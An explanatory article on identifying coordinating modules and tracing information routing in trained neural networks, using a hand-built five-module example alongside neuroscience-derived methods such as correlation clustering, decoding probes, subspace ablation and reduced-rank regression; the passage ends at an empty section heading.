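# Identifying coordinating modules and tracing information routing in trained neural networks

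## Modules, activity and information in a trained network

Researchers who study trained neural networks often want to know how the information a task requires moves between parts of a network, and whether one part combines or directs what the others supply. Working with brain recordings, neuroscientists developed many of the methods that address these questions. Activity flow mapping, for example, predicts the activity of one brain region from the activity of the rest. Related tools now exist for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own state back in, and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

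### Units, weights and activity

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which holds one number at a time. Weights join the units: a weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit's value counts towards another's. To compute the value of unit j, the network multiplies the value of every unit that feeds it by the weight between them, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

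xⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

A common choice of f keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Ito, Hearne and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Computational Relevance of Brain Network Organization*, take the weighted sum to be the computation that brains and artificial networks share, so they expect methods to carry over between the two. Training adjusts the weights, which usually stay fixed afterwards. The units' values, which change with every input, are the network's activity.

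A module is a group of units that an analyst treats as one component. It may be a layer, an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text), an expert (one of several parallel sub-networks, of which only a few run on a given input) or a cluster of units found by analysis. A module's activity is the list of numbers its units output for a given input.

The boundaries of a module are partly a matter of choice. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) defined a module as a cluster of hidden units with similar function, and found that measuring similarity upstream of the units gave consistently different clusters from measuring it downstream. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a module can instead be a subspace, meaning a set of weighted combinations of units, so two functions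 may share every unit and still be separable.

### A constructed network with five modules

The weights of the network in this example are set by hand rather than learned through training, so the true routes are known and can be compared with those a method finds.

The task has two inputs, a rule r and a stimulus s. Each is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally frequent. The correct response is r times s: under rule +1 the network should report the stimulus, and under rule −1 it should report the opposite. Module R has one unit, which holds r, and module S has one unit, which holds s. Module H has four units, one for each pair (a, b) of signs, with activity

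max(0, (a·r + b·s)/2)

If both signs match the inputs, the expression is 1. If only one matches, the two terms cancel to 0. If neither matches, the sum is −1, which the function replaces with 0. So exactly one H unit is on in every trial. Module O produces the response by adding the two H units whose two signs are the same and subtracting the two whose signs differ. Module D copies r from R and sends nothing onward.

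| r (in R) | s (in S) | H unit that is on | D | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+, +) | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (+, −) | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−, +) | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−, −) | −1 | +1 |

The true links are R to H, S to H, R to D and H to O.

### Three meanings of "connected"

Two modules may be connected in the plain sense that weights join them. R is connected to H and D in this sense, but has no weights to O.

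Two nodes may also be connected statistically, which neuroscientists call functional connectivity. *Critical elements for connectivity analysis of brain networks* (2019) defines it as any statistical dependence between the activities of two nodes, with no assumption about causes. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) applied this idea to artificial networks. It passed a dataset through a trained network, listed each neuron's outputs across all the data points, and computed the Pearson correlation (a measure of linear association that runs from −1 to 1) between pairs of lists.

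Finally, one module may causally influence another, so that changing the first changes the second. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* calls one system's influence over another "effective connectivity". *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* (2022) quantifies this influence by defining the weight of a connection from neuron u to neuron v as the size of the effect that intervening on u will have on v.

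The three meanings can disagree even in a network of five modules. D and H have no weights between them, yet D correlates with each H unit at about 0.58 in absolute size, exactly as R does, because a third module, R, drives both. Forcing D to the opposite sign leaves H unchanged. R and O have zero correlation over all trials, because O equals r when s is +1 and −r when s is −1, and the two cases cancel. But flipping R flips O on every trial. A correlation matrix for this network would include a link between D and H that has no causal meaning and omit an influence of R on O that the whole task depends on.

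Correlations can still be useful for causal questions. According to *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling*, nobody can infer effective connectivity from functional connectivity alone, but once a causal hypothesis is in place, the statistical relations can serve as measures of causal strength. In the example, someone who already knew that R feeds H could use the correlation between them as a sensible measure of how strongly it does so, but could not discover the link from the correlation alone.

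### Decodability

A task variable is something that varies from trial to trial and matters to the task, such as r or s. Decodability is how accurately a classifier can predict a task variable from a module's activity on trials not used to fit the classifier. The analyst records the module's activity on many trials, labels each trial with the variable's value, fits a classifier to some of the trials, and counts its correct answers on the rest. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the activities with a threshold. For a variable with two equally frequent values, guessing is correct 50% of the time. Interpretability researchers call such classifiers probes (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

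The classifier has to be tested on trials that weren't used to fit it. A module with a thousand units gives a linear classifier a thousand adjustable numbers, and with only a hundred trials some setting of them will nearly always sort the trials perfectly, even if the labels are random. Ito and colleagues note more generally that testing on independent data guards against overestimates caused by a model's complexity. The standard procedure is cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the trials into, say, ten parts, fits the classifier on nine, scores it on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been the test set, and averages the scores. How the analyst splits the trials also affects what the score means. If the classifier for r is fitted on three of the four combinations of r and s and tested on the fourth, a classifier on R's activity still succeeds, because R holds r in the same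 form throughout. A classifier on H's activity fails because the unit that is active in the test trials was silent in all the trials used for fitting.

When the fitting data include all four combinations, a linear classifier reads r perfectly from R, D and H, but no better than chance from S or O. It reads the product r·s perfectly from H and from O. From R and S together it can get at most three of the four combinations right, even though R and S fully determine the product. H puts the information in R and S into a form that a weighted sum can use, without adding to it. Low decodability may therefore reflect the classifier's limits rather than missing information. He and colleagues note that a linear decoder may be too restrictive, while an unrestricted one may carry out computations that the rest of the network never does.

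High decodability has a different weakness, since a decoder can recover r from D with perfect accuracy even though D has no effect on the response. He and colleagues state that, for both brains and artificial networks, without a causal manipulation there is no guarantee that the system needs the information a decoder finds.

### Hubs and coordinating modules

A hub is a module that ranks high on a stated measure of connection to many other modules. The measure needs to be stated because there is no settled formula for a hub. *Network Analyses and Nervous System Disorders* (2017) calls the mathematical definition "a bit nebulous" and reports that most researchers pick nodes with a high value on some centrality statistic. The simplest of these is degree, the number of links a node has. The paper also distinguishes provincial hubs, whose links stay mostly within their own group, from connector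 hubs, whose links reach several groups.

The ranking depends on which kind of link one counts. By weights, H has links to three modules, R to two, and S, D and O to one each. By non-zero correlations, H has four links, R and D have two each, and S and O have one each, so D, the dead end, ties with R, the source of the rule. *Clique of functional hubs orchestrates population bursts in developmentally regulated neural networks* (2014) reported a much larger discrepancy in a simulated network of biological neurons. Four neurons were critical to the network's collective bursts. Each fired reliably before 83 to 90 other cells, which put it among the leading functional hubs, but had fewer than 16 structural connections, compared with an average of 23.

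A coordinating module is a hub that combines or directs information from other modules in a way the task depends on. A module's rank as a hub cannot establish that it has this function, though neuroscientists often infer one from the other. Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks*, begin by stating that hubs integrate and distribute information, then challenge earlier work that had located the brain's hubs by degree. *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing C. elegans nervous system* (2009) sorted the worm's neurons by their links within and between groups. It suggested only as a possibility that provincial hubs coordinate activity locally while connector hubs integrate it across the system, which seems to be as much as this kind of evidence can support.

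In the constructed network, H is the coordinating module. It receives both r and s, neither of which determines the response alone. Ablating H (removing its contribution, here by setting it to zero) leaves O at zero on every trial, while ablating D does not change O. The role of R is less obvious, but it is probably better to call both R and S sources, since neither receives anything from another module. R could be said to direct the information from S, because r decides whether the response follows the stimulus or reverses it, but the product is symmetric, so the same argument would make S the director of R.

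### Why the weights do not settle the matter

Neuroscientists have to estimate connections from recordings, but anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read every weight, so it is fair to ask what is left to learn about the network.

One answer is that a list of weights does not specify a task. Ito and colleagues argue that even a complete map of a brain's connections would show only the routes signals could take, not what information travels along them or what it is for. The same holds for the constructed network. Its weight from R to D is 1, while its weights from R to the H units have magnitude ½. Ranking the routes out of R by weight magnitude would therefore put the route to D first, even though the task never uses it.

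The modules visible in a network's weights also do not reliably match its functional modules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) joined sub-networks by connections of varying sparsity and found that only a very high degree of structural separation ensured that the sub-networks specialized. The task required them to exchange only one bit, so the threshold may well differ when modules have more to communicate. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes separate modularity scores from a recurrent network's weights and from the correlations between its neurons.

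Another difficulty is that influence can change while the weights stay the same. Flipping r from +1 to −1 switches the H unit (+, +) off if s is +1, but has no effect on it if s is −1, because the unit is already off. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, measured such a change in five language models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Their prompts stated which of the connections A→B, B→C and A→C were present in a small graph, then asked either whether the path from A through B to C existed or whether the direct connection from A to C did. The facts and the weights were identical under both questions. They shifted the output of an attention head by a fixed amount along a chosen direction and measured the response later in the model. In the smallest model, switching from the path question to the direct one raised an early head's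 influence on one later head from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and changed its influence on another from −0.0145 to 0.00101. These values are specific to the chosen direction and size of shift, and they include effects that pass through other components.

Mohapatra and Bassett also keep a component's influence on later components separate from its importance, which they define as the drop in the model's preference for the correct answer when the component's activity gives way to its average. A module may do a great deal to its neighbours and little to the answer, so the search for a coordinating module needs evidence of both kinds. The methods gather it in roughly this order, though some researchers measure information flow directly or trace routes by intervention without fitting any maps:

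1. Divide the network into modules.
2. Record the modules' activity over many trials and fit linear maps, matrices estimated by regression, that predict one module's activity from another's.
3. Use the maps to predict each module's activity from that of the other modules, on trials that played no part in the fitting.
4. Test whether the predicted activity still carries the task variable in the form that the target module itself uses.
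5. Rank the modules as hubs on a stated measure.
6. Intervene on the modules that rank highest, and on some that do not, and see whether performance on the task changes as the ranking implies.

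## Dividing a trained network into modules

How an analyst divides a network limits what later steps can find. A map fitted between two modules cannot detect information passing between groups of units inside the same module. If the analyst splits a module in two, information passing within it looks like communication between modules. Researchers have divided networks by architecture, by correlations between units, by the tasks that units respond to, and by subspaces that need not align with single units.

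### Layers, heads and experts

The quickest way to divide a network is to use the parts its designers built. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a feed-forward block, a set of units that processes each token (a word or part of a word) separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, several feed-forward blocks, called experts, replace the single block, and a small router chooses among them for each token. An analyst can read these boundaries from the model's code without recording any activity, and two teams studying the same model will start from the same modules.

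Ordinary training does not make functions follow these boundaries, however. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) searched six language models for the feed-forward units that matter most to language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The four sets of units were largely distinct but lay mainly in the same middle and late layers, though language units also appeared in early layers. Treating each layer as one module would therefore merge units that serve different functions. Experts divide the network more finely, but Han and colleagues note that engineers adopted them largely for efficiency, so there is little reason to assume that an expert in an ordinary model corresponds to a function.

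### Correlated activity

Boundaries can also come from the activity itself. The analyst starts from the functional connectivity between units, here the correlation between each pair, and looks for groups whose members correlate more strongly with one another than expected. Modularity maximisation scores a proposed grouping as follows:

Bᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ

Q = Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ δ(σᵢ, σⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the observed correlation between units i and j, Pᵢⱼ is the value expected under a null model, and σᵢ is the label of the module containing unit i. δ is 1 if two labels match and 0 otherwise, so Q sums the excess correlation, Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ, only over pairs in the same module. The null model usually preserves each unit's total connection strength, so that a unit that correlates with nearly all the others does not distort the grouping. Published values of Q are normally this sum divided by the total strength of the connections.

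Even a small network has too many possible groupings to score them all. The Louvain method starts with every unit in its own module and moves units one at a time into whichever module raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each module as a single node and repeats the procedure. The final grouping may not be the best one, and may depend on the order in which the method visited the units.

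In the constructed network, with zero as the expected correlation and each pair of units counted once, the highest-scoring grouping has a Q of about 4.13. It puts R and D together with the H units (+, +) and (+, −), S with (−, +), and O with (−, −). The five modules as designed score −2, which is worse than leaving every unit on its own, because only one H unit is on at a time and every pair of H units therefore has a correlation of −⅓. A method that groups units by positive correlation tends to separate units that take turns doing one job, and in this case it breaks up the coordinating module.

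*Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2024) applied the Louvain method to recurrent networks of 100 units, using a version of Q that handles positive and negative correlations separately. In one task, the network had to report which of two noisy stimuli came from the distribution with the higher mean. The method found four modules. Two of them had average activity that tracked the accumulated difference between the stimuli, one rising with it (r = 0.78) and the other falling (r = −0.86). The other two were active at the start and end of the fixation period, during which the network has to withhold its response. In another 100 trained networks, the corresponding correlations averaged 0.73 and −0.74, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.21, so some networks fitted the pattern much less well than the example. Replacing each unit's activity with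 its module's average lost a moderate amount of detail, but the result still correlated with the original at 0.71.

Lesions then tested whether the network used these modules. Cutting the connections from module 1 to the output units reduced accuracy to nearly 0% on trials where stimulus 1 was the right answer and had no effect on the others. Cutting those from module 2 did the reverse. The network's decision is whichever output unit is more active, so cutting off the units that push towards one answer makes the network choose the other on every trial. The result therefore establishes that each module drives a response, but not that the two compute separately.

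In a more direct test of the computation, Tanner and colleagues drove one stimulus input strongly and measured how far from the decision boundary the network's state settled. They then cut positive connections within a module, this time defining modules by the weights from the input units. Across 100 networks, damaging module 1 brought the state closer to the boundary when they drove stimulus 1 but had little effect when they drove stimulus 2. Damaging module 2 brought the state closer mainly when they drove stimulus 2.

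Tanner and colleagues also found that correlation modules appear without any training. When two input units sent random signals through random weights to 100 other units, the modules matched the signs of the incoming weights. Random recurrent networks with the same input weights but different recurrent weights had similar correlation matrices (mean r = 0.47). Part of a grouping may therefore reflect how input enters the network rather than what the network computes. Module membership also changes with the task. In a network trained on two tasks, the grouping alone was enough to identify the current task, so a single grouping fitted to all the trials may describe neither task well.

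### Task selectivity

If the analyst already knows the tasks, it is possible to group units by when they vary. For two tasks A and B, the fractional task variance of unit i is

FTVᵢ(A, B) = (Var_A(hᵢ) − Var_B(hᵢ)) / (Var_A(hᵢ) + Var_B(hᵢ))

where Var_A(hᵢ) is the variance of the unit's activity across trials of task A. The score is +1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both.

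Suppose we treat the two rules in the constructed network as two tasks. The H units (+, +) and (+, −) then score +1 and the other two score −1, so H becomes two specialised modules. S and O score 0. R and D hold the rule, which does not change within a task, so their variance is zero in both tasks and they have no score. This method can therefore leave out a unit that signals which task the rest of the network should perform.

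Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) extended the idea to networks trained on 15 tasks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They split each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, and measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each period. They sorted the units by these variances using hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar items first. The clusters matched kinds of computation more closely than individual tasks. For example, one group of units varied during the response periods of tasks that required an answer from memory, and another varied during the response periods of tasks that required an immediate reaction.

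Driscoll and colleagues explain the clusters as implementing dynamical motifs, patterns of activity over time that perform a particular computation and recur across tasks. For several tasks that require remembering a direction, the network used the same ring attractor, a ring of states where its activity can come to rest, each storing one direction. To test whether two tasks shared a motif, the researchers gradually changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's and tracked the resting states. If the states changed smoothly, this indicated a shared motif. A sudden jump was less conclusive, because the states might have changed smoothly along a different route between the two inputs.

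Lesions to the clusters had correspondingly narrow effects. Setting one cluster's output to zero impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. The intact network rotates the ring attractor into directions that affect the output units. The lesion prevented this rotation but barely disturbed the stimulus period of the same tasks. Silencing a cluster used for responses in the direction opposite to the stimulus had little effect on tasks that required a response towards the stimulus. The cluster boundaries are less certain, however. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that they cut the tree at an arbitrary point, and they had to combine neighbouring clusters to lesion the two memory motifs.

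For language models, Han and colleagues selected units by their estimated effect on the answer instead of their variance. They assembled 46 tasks and wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so that the correct answer changed. Each unit then received the score

scoreᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(altered)) · ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is the unit's activity and L measures the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. The first factor is large if the unit responds to the detail, and the second if the output is sensitive to the unit. Together they approximate the effect of swapping in the unit's activity from the altered problem.

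The models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of the units with positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model. The overlap between two lists, meaning the units on both as a share of the units on either, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the lists are equally long, two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of each list, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Tasks in the same domain therefore share far more units than tasks in different domains do, and far more than chance would predict, but most of the units on each list are still not shared.

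The ablations separated the domains more sharply. The researchers took the top units for one task and, while the model worked on a problem from another task, replaced those units' activity with their values from the altered version of that problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5% when they did not.

| Domain of the ablated units | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
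|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Formal reasoning dominates the average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, which give 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. The case for a separate module is considerably weaker for social reasoning. The scoring method can also miss units that matter for coordination. A unit that encodes whether a problem is arithmetic has the same activity in both versions of the problem, so it scores zero however much the model depends on it. R and D in the constructed network score zero for the same reason.

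### Subspaces

All the divisions so far assign whole units to modules, but in H, weighted sums of the same four units give three different variables. Adding (+, +) and (+, −) and subtracting the other two gives r. Adding (+, +) and (−, +) and subtracting the other two gives s. The combination that O uses gives r·s. Each sum uses all four units equally. The three directions are at right angles and O reads only the product, so an analyst could remove the r direction from H and O would still be correct on every trial.

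Saha and colleagues developed a way to find such subspaces in trained networks and test them by ablation. They multiply a layer's activity by a matrix and split the result into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual. The matrix can be a permutation matrix, which only reorders the units, an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the activity, or a general linear (invertible) matrix, which can also stretch and shear it. They train the matrix so that a linear readout can produce each task's correct output from that task's block. They then run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, transform the activity back, and measure accuracy on both tasks.

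They summarise the four accuracy drops in a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0)

Δˢᵉˡ is the drop on the task whose own block is missing, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop on the other task. The index subtracts the larger collateral drop from the smaller selective drop, so a single clean lesion cannot produce a high score. For example, selective drops of 0.7 and 0.6 with collateral drops of 0.05 and 0.1 give an index of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

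The networks had learned 11 cognitive tasks. The main comparison was between Anti, in which the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus, and DM1, in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus function, which keeps activity positive, and others used tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

| Network | Single units | Orthogonal subspaces | Linear subspaces |
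|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

By fractional task variance, 74% of the softplus units were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% of the tanh units. The tanh network also has modules for these tasks, but they do not align with individual units, so an analysis of units alone would miss them. Driscoll and colleagues had already reported such clusters in tanh networks. They suggested that when activity can only be positive and training penalises high activity, giving two computations different units keeps them from interfering with the smallest penalty. Every orthogonal matrix is also linear, so the best linear score cannot be lower than the best orthogonal score. The value of 0.70 in the softplus row therefore suggests that the search does not always find the best matrix.

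These scores are for one pair of tasks that share no computation. For pairs that do share a computation, the highest index at any setting was 0.052, as expected of a sound method if there is nothing to separate.

A second experiment distinguishes directions that can be decoded from directions the network needs. The network received evidence about motion and colour and had to report one or the other, depending on a cue. Regression found a single direction that predicted the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing a 15-dimensional linear subspace cut accuracy by about 39% on motion trials and by less than 4% on colour trials. Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in vision models and syntax from meaning in language models. For these models, they measured which inputs lie close together in each subspace but did not ablate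 anything. Those results indicate that the information is separable, but not whether the models use it separately.

### How the division changes the hubs

Counting the links between modules in the constructed network gives a different ranking for each division, although the weights stay exactly the same.

| Division | Modules | Links to other modules, by weights |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | R, S, H, D, O | H 3; R 2; S, D and O 1 each |
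| H split by task variance | R, S, two halves of H, D, O | R and both halves of H 3 each; S and O 2 each; D 1 |
| Single units | all eight units | R 5; S and O 4 each; H units 3 each; D 1 |
| Highest Q | the three correlation groups | 2 each |

H is the hub in the first division. Splitting H into single units makes R the hub, with five links, only because R now sends its output to four modules instead of one. Under the correlation grouping, no module ranks above another, so there is no hub.

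Dividing a larger network by task carries a particular risk of missing a coordinating module, because such a module may well serve many tasks. Han and colleagues classify units that matter to two or more domains as shared, and so keep them out of the four domain-specific groups. In Saha and colleagues' method, anything both tasks need tends to end up in the residual, which they found can hold or support task information common to both. A search for hubs only among the specialised modules would miss a coordinator in either. It seems wise to treat the shared units or the residual as a module too, and to rank the hubs under more than one division, because a hub that appears under only one may be a product of where the boundaries were drawn.

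### Checking that a division is stable

The easiest check is to rerun the clustering from different random starting points and compare the groupings. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree by counting the pairs of units that both put together or both separate, then correcting for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Varying any threshold is equally easy. Han and colleagues, for example, repeated their overlap analysis with lists ranging from the top 0.05% to the top 5% of units.

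Stability across separately trained networks is harder to measure because unit 12 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 12 in another, so researchers compare what the modules do instead of which units they contain. Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks at each of 48 settings and compared which task periods were grouped together. Han and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by overlap in each of their six models, and the rankings agreed well (mean Kendall's τ of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

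Even with this agreement, the structure might be one that any network would show, so a division also needs a null comparison. The most common one shuffles the module labels. Tanner and colleagues grouped units by how their next states responded to small changes in the rest of the network, applied that grouping to the correlation matrix, and obtained a Q of 0.31, well above the values from 1,000 shuffles. They report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to come from counting 1,000 shuffles, so they presumably assumed a shape for the null distribution. Shuffled labels are also an easy standard to beat, because shuffling destroys all structure, including the kind that random weights produce.

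Untrained networks are a more demanding comparison. Driscoll and colleagues found that the pattern of similarity between task periods agreed more closely among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so the architecture and inputs alone do not account for it. For subspaces, a flexible enough matrix could separate anything. Saha and colleagues tested this in ten networks trained on the motion and colour task. The learned matrices had a mean index of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for matrices trained on shuffled targets and 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching.

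Han and colleagues used GPT-2 instead of an untrained network. GPT-2 is an older language model that performs no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. Its units still separated language from everything else, but they did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Only the division among kinds of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model being able to solve the problems.

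## Fitting linear maps between modules

After the modules are chosen, the next step is to fit linear maps that predict the activity of one module (the target) from that of another (the source). These maps are easy to compute and score, but they can predict well when the source has no connection to the target and poorly when it has one. Both cases occur in the constructed network.

### Preparing and scoring the data

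The analyst runs the network on many trials and stores the source module's activity in a matrix X, with one row per trial and one column per unit. A matrix Y holds the target module's activity on the same trials. The model is

Y ≈ XW

where W has one row per source unit and one column per target unit. Column j of W holds the weights that best predict target unit j.

Before fitting, the analyst normally subtracts each unit's mean, so that the map accounts only for variation around the average. Some researchers instead subtract a separate mean for each condition, such as each stimulus. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, consider this appropriate if the stimulus reaches the target by a path that bypasses the source, but they regard neither choice as correct in general. The choice matters more in artificial networks, because many of them produce exactly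 the same activity whenever the input is the same. In the constructed network, subtracting the mean for each combination of r and s would leave only zeros.

The analyst then fits W on some of the trials and scores it on the rest by the share of variance it explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a target unit's activity, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. The score can be negative on held-out trials, because a map that has fitted noise may predict worse than the mean does.

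### Least squares and ridge regression

Least squares picks the W with the smallest total squared error on the fitting trials:

W_LS = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

This is sufficient when there are many more trials than source units and no source unit is a weighted sum of the others. If either condition fails badly enough, XᵀX has no inverse. Module H fails the second condition because exactly one of its four units is on in each trial, so their values always add up to 1, and to 0 once the analyst subtracts the means. Adding the same number to all four weights from H to O would not change any prediction, so the data determine the predictions but not the individual weights.

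Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights:

W_ridge = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that the analyst usually chooses by cross-validation. The extra term guarantees that the inverse exists and pulls the weights towards zero, which helps if trials are scarce or source units are nearly redundant. Scarce trials are less of a problem in an artificial network, because the analyst can run it on as many inputs as time allows, but more trials don't make the units less redundant.

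### Reduced-rank regression

The third method limits how many directions of source activity the map can use. A map of rank k can be written as

W = UVᵀ

where U and V each have k columns. The columns of U combine the source units into k numbers, and the columns of V spread those numbers over the target units. Any change in the source that leaves all k numbers the same has no effect on the prediction.

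To fit the map, the analyst computes W_LS, applies principal components analysis to the predictions XW_LS, and keeps the k directions along which they vary most. If V_k holds those directions, the result is

W_k = W_LS V_k V_kᵀ

Keeping the k largest components of W_LS itself ignores how much the source activity varies, as Wu and Pillow explain. Suppose one source direction has a weight of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a variance of 9. Each direction adds its squared weight times its variance to the target's variance, so the first adds 4 and the second adds 9. A rank-one map should therefore keep the second direction, even though its weight is smaller.

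The linear map that predicts the four H units from R and S has rank two. Limiting it to rank one halves the variance explained, because r and s contribute equally. Reduced-rank regression is worth using when you want to know the number of directions, or when a full map has too many weights to estimate reliably.

### Communication subspaces

If a low-rank map predicts the target about as well as a full one, the few source directions it uses form a communication subspace. The idea comes from *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace* (Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues, 2019), which analyzed recordings from two visual areas of the monkey brain, V1 and V2. Only a small set of patterns in V1's trial-to-trial fluctuations predicted fluctuations in V2, and these were not the patterns that varied most within V1. The same analysis between two groups of V1 neurons was less selective,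 so the method does not find an equally small subspace for every pair of neuron groups.

A channel can be narrow even when many source neurons connect to the target. Byron Yu, one of the researchers, explained in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that this depends on how the connection weights are configured across the target neurons. In the constructed network, all four H units feed O, but O reads only the r·s direction, so the r and s directions stay private to H. The low rank is trivial here because O has one unit, and a map into one unit cannot have rank above one. A low rank would be informative about the connection if O had ten units that all read the product.

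The estimated number of directions also depends on the estimator. Wu and Pillow reanalysed one of Semedo and colleagues' sessions, with 111 neurons in V1 and 37 in V2. Without a penalty on the weights, held-out R² peaked at rank 4. Adding a ridge penalty raised R² at every rank, and it kept improving up to rank 7. Semedo and colleagues had used a more cautious rule, choosing the smallest rank whose score was within one standard error of the best.

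Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, applied the idea to a network with known connections. They trained a single-region recurrent network to respond to one of two stimuli, depending on the context. They then built a two-region network by hand, using the mechanism the trained network had learned. The first region received the stimuli and the second the context. A rank-one connection carried the selected stimulus from the first region to the second, and another carried the context back. The context signal pushed some units in the first region to a flat part of their input-output function, where they barely responded to the stimulus, while the other units still passed it on.

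To estimate the channels from activity, Barbosa and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pairs of weighted sums, one from each region, that correlate most strongly. It found two dimensions in each context, matching the two rank-one connections. The leading dimensions in the two contexts were at right angles to each other, even though the weights between the regions had not changed. A shift in an estimated communication subspace is therefore not evidence that the connections changed. The estimates also mixed forward and backward signals along the same dimensions, so the method was better at recovering the number of channels than at recovering what each one did.

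Wu and Pillow object to the name "communication subspace" because the regression could equally well reflect a third region that drives both regions, or signals that travel from the supposed target to the supposed source. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* uses the same low-rank model but calls the result an "additive interaction subspace" when the source and target activity come from the same moment.

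### Fitted maps in the constructed network

The following scores are for least-squares maps with enough trials that sampling error is negligible.

| Source | Target | R² | True links |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and S | each H unit | 2/3 | R to H, S to H |
| R | each H unit | 1/3 | R to H |
| D | each H unit | 1/3 | none |
| H | O | 1 | H to O |
| H | R | 1 | R to H only |
| R and S | O | 0 | through H |

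The scores for H follow from writing out its activity. For the inputs that occur, the unit (a, b) equals

¼ + a·r/4 + b·s/4 + a·b·r·s/4

The three terms that vary are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A linear map from R and S can produce the first two but not the product, so it explains two thirds of the variance in H. O contains only the product, so a linear map from R and S explains none of its variance. Even where a fitted weight corresponds to a real connection, its size is wrong. R's fitted weight on each H unit has magnitude ¼, but the network's actual weight has magnitude ½.

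Fitting a separate map under each rule helps with the nonlinearity. S then predicts O perfectly, with a weight of +1 under rule +1 and −1 under rule −1. But R is constant within each rule, so neither map includes its influence, and an analyst would have to compare the two maps to find it. Semedo and colleagues also fitted a separate map for each stimulus condition. Wu and Pillow warn that communication can be high-dimensional across all conditions even when the map in each one is low-dimensional.

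The regression from H to R scores perfectly because a weighted sum of H's units recovers r exactly, even though R sends input to H and receives none back. Regression from a module that combines inputs back to one of those inputs may well score higher than regression in the true direction, as it does here, so choosing the direction with the higher R² would get this link backwards.

D predicts each H unit as well as R does because R is the source of both D and H. R and D are also perfectly collinear, so if the analyst uses both as predictors, least squares cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. For the unit (+, +), any two weights that sum to ¼ give the same predictions, including 5 for R and −4.75 for D.

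Ridge regression resolves the tie by splitting the weight equally, since two equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. With 100 balanced trials and λ = 10, R and D each receive about 0.119 and S receives about 0.227. Ranking modules by weight would put S well above R, although the two contribute equally to H. The equal split also depends on scale. If D held 2r instead of r, a small ridge penalty would assign it four fifths of the prediction, because D could then make the same contribution with a smaller weight. Rescaling every unit to the same variance before fitting prevents this, but D still gets half the credit.

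*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that this kind of ambiguity can bias estimates, which is harder to notice than an increase in their spread. It also reports that choosing which connections to include before estimating their strength reduced the bias.

### Strong recurrence and indirect paths

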